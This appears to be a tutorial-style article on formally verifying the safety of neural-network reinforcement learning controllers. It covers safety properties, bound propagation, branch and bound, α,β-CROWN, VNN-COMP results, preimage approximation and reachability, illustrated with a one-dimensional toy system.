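# Formal verification of safety for reinforcement learning control policies

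## Policies, closed loops and safety properties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the program receives a description of the situation, outputs an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the program to maximize the total reward. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, trace reinforcement learning's original purpose to controllers for physical machines, where a mistake can break something or hurt someone. Formal verification, which comes from hardware and software engineering, uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. For a learned controller, the requirement is usually that a particular bad thing never happens.

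### The closed loop

The standard model of the learning problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for a car, its position and speed), a set of actions (steering, braking), a transition rule that gives the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states, and a reward for each state and action. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action. If the policy receives only sensor readings, its input is an observation, which may omit part of the state. Control engineers use different letters for the same objects. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, writes the dynamics as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + ε_t, where x is the state, u is the action and ε is noise.

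The policy is now usually a neural network, which is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The policy and the system it controls together form a closed loop, because each action changes the next input. A system with a single number as its state is enough to show most of what follows:

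next x = 1.1x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.05.

With no control and no disturbance, x grows by a tenth at every step, so something has to push back. The term w is the disturbance, a gust of wind perhaps, about which the designer knows only the bound. The system is safe while |x| ≤ 1. The policy is a network with two ReLU units:

u = −0.6·ReLU(x) + 0.6·ReLU(−x).

For positive x, the second unit outputs zero and u = −0.6x. For negative x, the first unit outputs zero and u is again −0.6x. The closed-loop system therefore moves from x to 0.5x + w. From any state with |x| ≤ 1, the next state has absolute value at most 0.55, so the system never leaves the safe set.

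### Why good results prove nothing about the worst case

Training maximises an expected sum of rewards, J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)], where π is the policy and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. Because this is an average, good everyday performance can outweigh rare disasters. Suppose a driving policy earns 100 on an ordinary trip and nothing on a trip that ends in a crash, and crashes once in 10,000 trips. It averages 99.99, which beats a slower policy that never crashes and earns 99.9. With a penalty of 10,000 for a crash, the slower policy scores higher, but a fast policy that crashes once in a million trips would still beat it.

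A common remedy is to give safety its own account. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for unsafe behaviour and requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget B:

E[Σ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ B.

If a collision has a cost of 1 and B is 0.01, the constraint permits one collision in every hundred episodes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy can satisfy such a constraint and still produce isolated unsafe actions. The cost can also be a proxy for the harm. In his highway-merging experiments, it measured closeness to other vehicles because collisions were too rare in short simulations to be a useful signal.

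A theorem about constrained learning may not guarantee that every trajectory is safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds expected cost with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, so single trajectories may still exceed the limit. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that requiring a system never to enter an unsafe region means limiting the largest cost along the trajectory with probability one. *TCRL* (2026) constrains the worst-case cost over disturbed observations, but it trains a second network to compute that cost, so the constrained quantity is a learned estimate. Even a constraint that correctly expresses the safety requirement does not ensure that the trained policy satisfies it.

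Random testing needs many episodes to find rare failures. If a policy fails with probability p per episode, then N independent episodes all pass with probability (1 − p)^N, so a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure takes roughly 3/p episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simulated humanoid trained to stand fell, in the median case, once in 110,000 episodes. Catching one fall with 95 per cent confidence would have taken over 300,000 episodes, more than training did. In a comparison of 50 versions of the policy by random testing, 36 never failed, so the tests could not rank those 36.

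Searching for failures worked much better than random testing. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on earlier, clumsier versions of the policy, used it to pick difficult starting positions, and found a fall with about 3,100 times fewer episodes. More recently, *DreamTest* (2026) reports new failures in trained agents on three benchmarks, after rerunning every case on the final agent and discarding failures already on record. But a search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that a policy is safe. When Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting positions that had caused falls during training, one of their humanoids never fell, although it did fall from other positions.

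### The four parts of a safety property

To prove that a closed loop is safe, we must first specify where it starts, what can disturb it, which states are unsafe and how many steps the proof covers. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write these as a set I of initial states, a set E of admissible perturbations, a set A(t) of unsafe states for each step t, and a horizon T. The system is safe if, for every t from 0 to T, no state that the loop can reach at step t from I under perturbations in E lies in A(t). The unsafe set can change with time, so it can represent a moving obstacle.

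In the toy system, I is the interval from −1 to 1, E is the interval from −0.05 to 0.05, the unsafe states are those with |x| > 1, and the horizon is unlimited. Whether the policy is safe depends on all of these. If the disturbance could reach 0.6 instead of 0.05, the same policy starting at x = 1 could reach the unsafe state x = 1.1 after one step. A claim that a policy is safe is therefore incomplete without these specifications.

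A digital controller acts at intervals, and a vehicle could hit an obstacle between two readings that both look safe. Kresse and colleagues therefore check a "tube" containing all states the system passes through between one action and the next. Avoiding danger is only half of a useful specification, since a robot that stays on its charger may never be in danger. Akinwande and colleagues call a system safe only if every trajectory also reaches a goal set. Most writers treat avoiding danger and reaching the goal as separate properties. Engineers state such properties in linear temporal logic, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. It uses different operators for "always not in collision" and "eventually at the goal". A collision happens at a definite moment, so a finite trajectory is enough to refute "always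 not in collision".

### Guarantees that sound alike

Several claims are called safety or confused with it. The table lists each claim and what it means in the toy system.

| Guarantee | What must hold | In the toy system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of one decision | For every input in a given set, the action is an allowed one | For x between 0.5 and 1, u is at most −0.3, a push back towards zero |
| Safety over K steps | No reachable state is unsafe at steps 0 to K | After K steps, \|x\| ≤ 0.1 + 0.9·0.5^K |
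| Safety for unlimited time | No reachable state is ever unsafe | The set \|x\| ≤ 1 maps into \|x\| ≤ 0.55, at every step |
| Safety with a stated probability | The chance of meeting no unsafe state up to step K is at least 1 − δ | Relevant if w follows a bell curve with no hard bound |
| Stability | The state approaches a target and stays near it | With w = 0, x halves at each step |
| Robustness to changed observations | A sensor error up to a given size changes the action by no more than a stated amount | An error of 0.1 changes u by at most 0.06 |

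The first and the last concern only the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, whose network must never rank "forward" highest for any lidar reading within a certain noise level. This check doesn't use a model of the robot's motion, so it takes much less computation than checking the closed loop, and its tools are the most mature. But passing it doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid a collision. In an example from Kresse and colleagues, a car is in a safe position but already going too fast to brake in time, so every available action leads to a crash that only an earlier decision could have prevented.

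Robustness can mislead in the same way. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every time step and still violate safety over a long horizon. Suppose the toy system's policy is now u = −0.05x. Every action pushes towards the centre, and a sensor error of 0.1 changes the action by only 0.005, one twelfth as much as under the original policy. But the closed loop is now next x = 1.05x + w. From x = 0.5, with no disturbance or sensor error, the state reaches 0.99 after 14 steps and 1.04, outside the safe set, after 15. A robustness test could not have caught this because it does not take into account the factor 1.1 in the system's dynamics.

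Safety does not require robustness either. A policy that pushes x toward zero with a fixed force of 0.6 changes its output by 1.2 when x crosses zero, so near zero even a tiny sensor error can reverse the force. With accurate readings, the policy still keeps |x| below 0.65 after the first step.

Stability and safety also do not imply each other. The policy u = −2.1x turns the undisturbed loop into next x = −x, so a run starting at x = 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever, which is safe but never settles. If an obstacle is placed between 0.4 and 0.6, an undisturbed run of the original policy from x = 1 still settles at zero, but it is unsafe because its first step lands on 0.5, inside the obstacle.

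Probabilistic safety is weaker than worst-case safety, but sometimes it is the only kind available. If w is normally distributed, no bound on it holds for certain, so every safe state carries a small chance of leaving the safe set at the next step. Over unlimited time the chance of staying inside falls to zero, so a probabilistic guarantee needs a finite horizon. A budget on expected cost can provide such a guarantee. If the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode is at most δ, then the chance of at least one unsafe step is also at most δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version of this result for discounted costs, where the probability limit may be exceeded by an amount that vanishes as the discount factor approaches one. Meeting the probability limit does not imply meeting the budget, because a policy that rarely fails may stay in the unsafe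 region for a long time when it does. The bound is reliable only if the expectation itself has been established, and an average over test runs only estimates it.

### Sound, complete and over-approximate

A verifier is a program that takes a policy, a property and usually a model of the system, and tries to determine whether the property holds. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) allows three answers: "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "holds". It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and answers "violated" only when there is a real violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, but it is hard to be sound and still give useful answers.

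Most verifiers work with over-approximations, sets that are guaranteed to contain every true behaviour but may also contain impossible ones. In the toy system, the states reachable in one step from |x| ≤ 1 are exactly those between −0.55 and 0.55. A verifier that computes the looser interval from −0.9 to 0.9 can still return "holds", because everything in that interval is safe. If it computes −1.2 to 1.2, it should return "unknown", because the interval extends beyond the safe set and the unsafe states in it may not be reachable. Liu and colleagues note that some algorithms report a violation in this case, which here would be a false alarm. A verifier should return "violated" only if it has a concrete trajectory into the unsafe set or a proof that everything reachable is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues use the second condition to define a violation in the reachability setting, where the whole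 computed output set must be unsafe. A policy that does not meet this condition is not necessarily safe, because proving safety requires the computed set to miss the unsafe region entirely.

Complete verification of a single decision by a ReLU network is NP-hard, and the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Closed loops can be harder still, as Kresse and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm can settle every case. Because a proof attempt can fail for these reasons even when a policy is safe, failure is weak evidence that the policy is unsafe.

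Soundness is also limited to the mathematical object that the verifier analyses. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents constructions that exploit the difference between a network in full-precision arithmetic and the same network as deployed, and that provably mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

The toy system is easy to verify by hand because its two ReLU units happen to combine into the linear function −0.6x, which more than cancels the growth of 0.1x per step. A general-purpose verifier starts from the weights, the dynamics and the bound on w, and typically bounds each ReLU unit separately. Whether the resulting bound on the next state stays within |x| ≤ 1 depends on how much of the relationship between x and u these separate bounds preserve.

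## How a verifier bounds what a neural network does

A verifier checks a single decision of a policy over a region of inputs. Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier must determine whether any x in X gives an f(x) in Y. Such an x is a counterexample and refutes the property. If none exists, the property holds for every input in X. For the robot with an obstacle straight ahead, Marzari and colleagues let X contain the lidar readings within the noise level, and Y the outputs in which "forward" scores at least as high as every other action.

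The function f can include the system's dynamics as well as the policy. In the toy system, let f(x, w) = 1.1x + u + w be the next state, where u is the policy's output at x. X contains every pair (x, w) with x from −1 to 1 and w from −0.05 to 0.05, and Y contains the next states with absolute value above 1. If no counterexample exists, every step that starts with |x| ≤ 1 also ends with |x| ≤ 1, so a system that starts in this set stays safe forever.

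### Exact solvers and the ACAS Xu networks

A ReLU unit is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we fix which units are active, the network is a linear function, and the search for a counterexample becomes a set of linear inequalities that standard software solves quickly, provided that linear inequalities also describe X and Y. But n units have 2^n combinations of active and inactive, which is four for the toy policy and about 2 × 10^90 for a network with 300 units.

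There are two common ways to hand these combinations to a general-purpose solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic, so it can treat each ReLU as an either/or statement. A mixed-integer program uses a variable d for each unit, which must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between a lower bound L < 0 and an upper bound U > 0, its output y must satisfy

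y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·d, y ≤ z − L(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and setting d = 0 forces y = 0. Both encodings are exact, but in the worst case the solver still works through every combination. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives this as one reason the plain SMT approach does not scale to large networks.

The best-known test of exact solvers is a family of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and four turns. Each network has 300 ReLU units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, for example with 10 to 20 hidden units.

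Reluplex, the algorithm developed by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly corrects values that are out of bounds. Reluplex gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets the pair temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It repairs these violations along with the out-of-bounds values, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs fail. Katz and colleagues found that many units never needed a split, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more. They proved properties of single advisories rather than whole flights. For example, they proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course.

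Exact solving remained slow. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and that some did not finish.

Verification can be expected to be slow in the worst case, because a method that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Nobody knows a fast general method for that problem. To translate a formula into a network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For example, "A or C or not B" becomes ReLU(B − A − C). The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these units, so with inputs of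 0 and 1 it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 could also bring it to 1, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The second output detects such inputs by summing x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x, since each term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 therefore exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Because this short translation exists, network verification is called NP-hard. The competition that Ladner and colleagues run includes 100 networks built on this idea, half from satisfiable formulas and half from unsatisfiable ones, because the correct answers are known in advance.

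### Interval bounds

A faster approach is to compute an over-approximation of the set of outputs. The simplest version passes an interval through each layer. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper end of its input's interval and each negative weight by the lower end, then adds the results. ReLU is a non-decreasing function, so it maps an input interval [L, U] to [ReLU(L), ReLU(U)].

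In the toy system, x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. The action u = −0.6·ReLU(x) + 0.6·ReLU(−x) then lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The term 1.1x lies between −1.1 and 1.1, and w lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Adding these bounds gives a range of ±1.75 for the next state. This exceeds the safe range of ±1, so the verifier must return "unknown", even though the true range is ±0.55.

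The calculation fails because it ignores how u depends on x. The value 1.75 combines x = 1 with u = 0.6, but the policy outputs −0.6 when x = 1. Ignoring this dependence is a serious problem for a controller because its action is meant to counteract the state.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps much of that link by enclosing each quantity between two linear functions of the input. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU units need an approximation. For a unit whose input z lies between L and U, there are three cases:

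- If U ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0.
- If L ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z.
- If L < 0 < U, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The first two cases are exact. In the third, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval, and the lower line passes through the corner at zero. With L = −1, U = 1 and α = 0.5, the toy policy's two units satisfy

0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5,

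−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

To find the largest possible action, take the lower line for ReLU(x), which has a negative weight in u, and the upper line for ReLU(−x), which has a positive one:

u ≤ −0.6(0.5x) + 0.6(−0.5x + 0.5) = −0.6x + 0.3.

The same steps with the lines swapped give u ≥ −0.6x − 0.3. Adding 1.1x and the disturbance puts the next state between 0.5x − 0.35 and 0.5x + 0.35. For x from −1 to 1, the next state therefore stays within ±0.85. This range is wider than the true one but inside the safe set, so the verifier can return "holds".

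If both units use the same slope α, the upper bound on the next state is (0.8 − 0.6α)x + 0.35, which reaches 1.15 − 0.6α at x = 1. With α = 0 the bound is 1.15 and the proof fails. The proof succeeds with any α of at least 0.25, and α = 1 gives the exact bound, 0.55. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for a good slope without risking soundness. The method α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, adjusting the slopes of all units together. In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the bound and the true value.

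For a network with many layers, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. It replaces each unit by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, and rewrites the result in terms of the layer before. It repeats this until the bound is a linear function of the network's inputs. To minimize that function over a box, it takes the lower end of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper end of each input with a negative one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation required to that of the backward pass that computes gradients in training. The verifier also has to compute L and U for each unit, because the unit's lines depend on them. The tightest of the simple ways to do this is to run the same procedure with each unit in turn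 as the output. Loose values in the early layers widen the intervals in the later ones, so errors tend to build up with depth.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose to show whether a property holds, the verifier can divide X and try again on each part. This helps because the approximation is tighter when z has a narrower range. At z = 0, the upper line lies above the ReLU by −LU/(U − L), which is 0.5 for the interval from −1 to 1 and 0.25 for the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Smaller regions also leave more units with inputs entirely on one side of zero, where the approximation is exact.

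Splitting the toy system at x = 0 removes the error. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit is active and the second is inactive, so u = −0.6x exactly and the next state is 0.5x + w, which lies between −0.05 and 0.55. The other half is the mirror image, so the overall bound is ±0.55. Splitting also tightens the interval bounds, but more slowly. On the half from 0 to 1, they still allow a next state of 1.15. Splitting again at 0.5 and −0.5 reduces the interval bound to ±0.85, so four interval calculations give the same bound as a single linear one with α = 0.5.

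Branch and bound repeats this process. It keeps a list of unsettled regions, computes bounds for each, discards those where the property holds, and splits the rest. A counterexample in any region ends the search. The choice of where to split affects the running time. A simple rule cuts the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product, since that input contributes most to the uncertainty in the bound.

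Splitting input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes, which is feasible on a graphics processor that handles tens of thousands at a time. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and the same grid would have 10^3072 boxes. For such networks, verifiers split ReLU units instead, analysing one branch in which a chosen unit is active and another in which it is inactive. The method β-CROWN adds these conditions to the linear bounds. Splitting units can produce the same 2^n cases that exact solvers face, but good bounds can rule out a huge number of combinations after a few splits.

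### The α,β-CROWN verifier

The program α,β-CROWN combines these methods. Its basic task is to prove that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. For the toy system there are two such conditions, 1 − f(x, w) > 0 and 1 + f(x, w) > 0 (strictly, this excludes the permitted value of exactly 1, which makes no difference here). Li and colleagues describe three stages:

1. The program searches for a counterexample. Starting from many points in the box, it follows the gradient towards lower values of F and moves any point that leaves the box back inside. A point with F(x) ≤ 0 ends the run.
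2. If the search finds nothing, the program computes linear bounds once for the whole box. If the lower bound on F is positive, the property holds.
3. If the bounds are inconclusive, the program starts branch and bound, and continues to look for counterexamples in the smaller regions. If the time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

The verifier runs the stages that need less computation first because they settle many questions without the later stages. It answers "holds" only when the bounds prove the property, not when a search fails to find a counterexample.

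The same procedure works for any function built from operations that have linear upper and lower bounds. The program accepts addition, multiplication, division, powers, exponentials, logarithms, square roots and trigonometric functions, and common neural network operations such as convolutions, tanh, sigmoid and softmax. For sin(x) between 0 and π, the lower line joins two points on the curve and the upper line touches it. For a product xy with x ≥ L_x and y ≥ L_y, a valid lower bound is L_y·x + L_x·y − L_x·L_y, because (x − L_x)(y − L_y) ≥ 0. A user can therefore write the policy, the equations of motion and the safety condition as a single function. The bounds keep some of the links between these parts, as they did in the toy system.

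The input region has to be a box, but a controller's properties often concern regions of other shapes. Such a region can be written as a condition in the property instead. For example, "if ‖x‖ ≤ 1, then g(x) < 0" becomes "‖x‖ > 1 or g(x) < 0", which the program can check over a box containing the region. The program handles "or" by requiring at least one of several functions to be positive, and "and" by checking each part separately. The bounds are also differentiable, so a training procedure can optimise them directly.

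### Results on control networks

The yearly competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on common problems and equally expensive cloud machines. In its main track in July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Most of the problems concern images or text. Five sets involve controllers:

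| Problem set | What the network contains | Problems | Tools that settled all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advisory policy for aircraft | 186 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | Camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft, with an image generator in front | 60 | 9 |
| cersyve | Policy, dynamics and a function meant to certify safety | 12 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Policy, dynamics of a quadrotor drone and a function meant to certify stability | 80 | 2 |
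| Cruise control | Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 1 |

Verifiers have made large progress on ACAS Xu. Three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems. Much of this success depends on splitting. SuperSimple, a baseline that uses the same software for linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but has no branch and bound, settled 92 of the 186. On cersyve, it found all six counterexamples but proved none of the six properties that hold.

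These controllers are small. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters and the cersyve networks between 1,000 and 4,000, with two to six inputs. The taxiing controller takes images, but the verified network has only four inputs, because a second neural network generates the image from two state variables and two numbers that describe changes in the surroundings. The proof covers only images that the second network can produce. LSNC-ReLU replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so a proof about the imitation does not automatically apply to the drone.

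The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the size of the input region and the kinds of operations in the network also matter. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where some of the properties allow only a single pixel to change. It settled 123 of 200 problems for two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each. Those two are transformers, whose layers multiply computed quantities together, and every pixel could change slightly.

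The competition is weaker evidence about soundness. For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a tool loses points for a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox estimates output ranges from samples, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound, yet it got full marks on LinearizeNN. A tool called ACT answered "holds" for all 200 transformer problems and received the top score. The designers of that set had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, so we can't tell from the score whether all 200 answers are correct.

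Other problem sets contain known or deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one penalty in the main track, on one of these sets, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 penalties, although this count also includes missing counterexamples. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every "holds" answer to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

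To allow for rounding, the 2026 rules accept a counterexample whose output misses the forbidden set by up to 0.0001, though its input must satisfy the constraints exactly. A tool that submits such a near miss gets full points, and a tool that answered "holds" on the same problem keeps its points too. At least one problem in the cruise control set seems to have earned points for both answers. α,β-CROWN answered "holds" on 34 of the 50 problems, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each answered "violated" on 17, and 34 and 17 add up to 51. When a controller's safety depends on a margin that small, increasing the margin is more important than getting a verdict.

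Tuning also affects the scores. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain that participants choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test problems. But many problem sets return each year, and some teams select a different method for each set. A tool may therefore perform worse on a new controller than its scores suggest.

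### Finding every unsafe input

A counterexample shows that a policy can fail, but not whether it fails at an isolated point or across a large part of the input region. It is harder to compute the whole set of inputs in X whose outputs lie in Y, called the preimage of Y. Engineers can use the preimage to collect more training data in the dangerous region, estimate the remaining risk, or decide when a backup controller should take over.

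Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula. In the network translated from a formula, the inputs that meet the two output conditions are exactly the assignments that make the formula true, so listing them all also counts the formula's solutions. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is already hard, and counting the solutions appears to be much harder.

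Practical methods therefore approximate only part of the preimage, using a collection of boxes. The quality of the result depends on its coverage, the share of the true preimage inside the boxes, and its error, the share of the boxes' volume outside the preimage. PREMAP uses linear bounds and splitting to find boxes that lie entirely inside the preimage, so its error is zero. It estimates coverage by sampling, since computing the preimage's true volume would be as hard as the original problem.

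A second group of methods accepts a small error in exchange for speed. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces RF-ProVe, which samples the network at 20,000 inputs and trains many small decision trees to separate inputs inside the preimage from those outside. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. The method keeps the boxes that seem to lie wholly inside the preimage, and tests doubtful ones with new samples. If n random samples from a box all pass, and n ≥ ln δ / ln R, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a fraction R of the box is inside the preimage. For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this takes 1,379 samples per box. Without the new samples, the error on two of the tasks was around 3.5 per cent instead of 0.3, because some boxes had contained only a few training points, all of which happened to be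 inside the preimage. The confidence level applies to each box separately, so the chance of accepting at least one bad box can be higher than 0.1 per cent when there are many boxes.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues reproduces the resulting comparison. VCAS is another set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The other three tasks, which have reinforcement learning policies, are balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and flying an aircraft into formation. ε-ProVe is an earlier sampling method that uses a single decision tree.

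| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
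| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| Lunarlander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times faster than the exact method but missed about 9 per cent of the preimage. The exact method could not handle the three larger tasks. Most of the coverage figures are close together because the methods stopped once they reached a preset target, which was 75 per cent for Cartpole and Lunarlander and 90 per cent for the other two. The methods differ clearly only on Dubin's rejoin, where PREMAP missed the target despite using over a thousand boxes and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems at 85 per cent.

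The survey describes these figures as coverage of the "unsafe preimage", but the original experiments map the inputs for which a network selects a particular action, such as one of the two pushes in Cartpole. This is still a fair test of the algorithms because the mathematics is the same. However, the figures do not measure how large or fragmented the unsafe regions of these policies are.

How much a missing region matters depends on how the map is used. If the boxes describe safe inputs, PREMAP's result is cautious, because everything inside them is safe and only some safe inputs are left out. If they describe unsafe inputs, the result is dangerous as the basis for a run-time guard, because with 75 per cent coverage, a guard that reacts only inside the boxes would ignore a quarter of the unsafe region. The guard instead needs an over-approximation of the unsafe set, which methods such as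 INVPROP compute by propagating linear bounds backwards from the forbidden outputs. Marzari and colleagues note that this approach also has limited scalability for large policies.

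## Safety over many steps: reachable sets and certificates

A bound on one step is not enough to prove that a whole trajectory is safe, because any error in the bound carries over into the next step. To verify the whole trajectory, a verifier can enclose the states possible after one step, then after two, and so on up to a horizon. Alternatively, it can look for a property that every step preserves, such as staying inside a certain set, and conclude that the property holds forever.

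### Propagating reachable sets

The reachable set after t steps contains every state that the closed loop can be in at that time. Computing it exactly is rarely possible, so the verifier computes an enclosure of the next states from the set of starting states. It then treats this enclosure as the new starting set and repeats. If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the horizon. If one overlaps, the answer is "unknown". Enclosures that also cover the motion between actions are called flowpipes.

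Forward reachability computes where the system can end up. Backward reachability reverses the procedure to compute the states from which the system can enter a given set, such as the set of collisions. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) treats the two as equally important for safety.

In the toy system, if |x| ≤ r at some step, linear bounds with slope α = 0.5 show that |x| ≤ 0.8r + 0.05 at the next. Starting from r = 1, this gives bounds of 0.85, 0.73, 0.634 and so on, converging to 0.25. The true bound is 0.5r + 0.05, which converges to 0.1. The computed enclosure therefore ends up 2.5 times as wide as the true one, but it never leaves the safe set.

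The input-output approach, which *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) calls the simplest, is cruder and does much worse. The verifier computes the full range of the network's outputs and assumes that any action in this range can occur in any state. In the toy system the actions range over ±0.6r, so the bound on the next state is 1.7r + 0.05. This gives 1.75 after one step, the same as the interval bounds, and about 216 after ten. A better network verifier would not help, because ±0.6r is already the exact range.

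In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) combined α,β-CROWN, which bounded the network's outputs, with Flow*, a tool that encloses the solutions of equations of motion. The combination settled 2 of 30 verification tasks, while their own tool, POLAR-Express, settled all 30. The combination did poorly because it passed only a range of actions to Flow*, which discarded the link between state and action, and not because α,β-CROWN's bounds are weak as such.

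### Why enclosures grow

An enclosure can grow even if the model of each step is exact. Suppose a system has two state variables, each step rotates the state by 45° around the origin, and the starting set is the square with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1. After one step, the square becomes a diamond that extends to √2 along each axis. A verifier that stores sets as upright boxes has to replace this diamond with the box |x| ≤ √2 and |y| ≤ √2. This box includes four corners that the system cannot reach, and the next step rotates those as well. The box grows by a factor of √2 per step, so after ten steps it is 32 times as wide. The true set never grows, and after ten steps it is the original square again.

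This is called the wrapping effect, and it can make a stable system look unstable. For example, if each step also shrinks the state by a fifth, the true set extends to only 0.11 after ten steps, while the box extends to 3.4.

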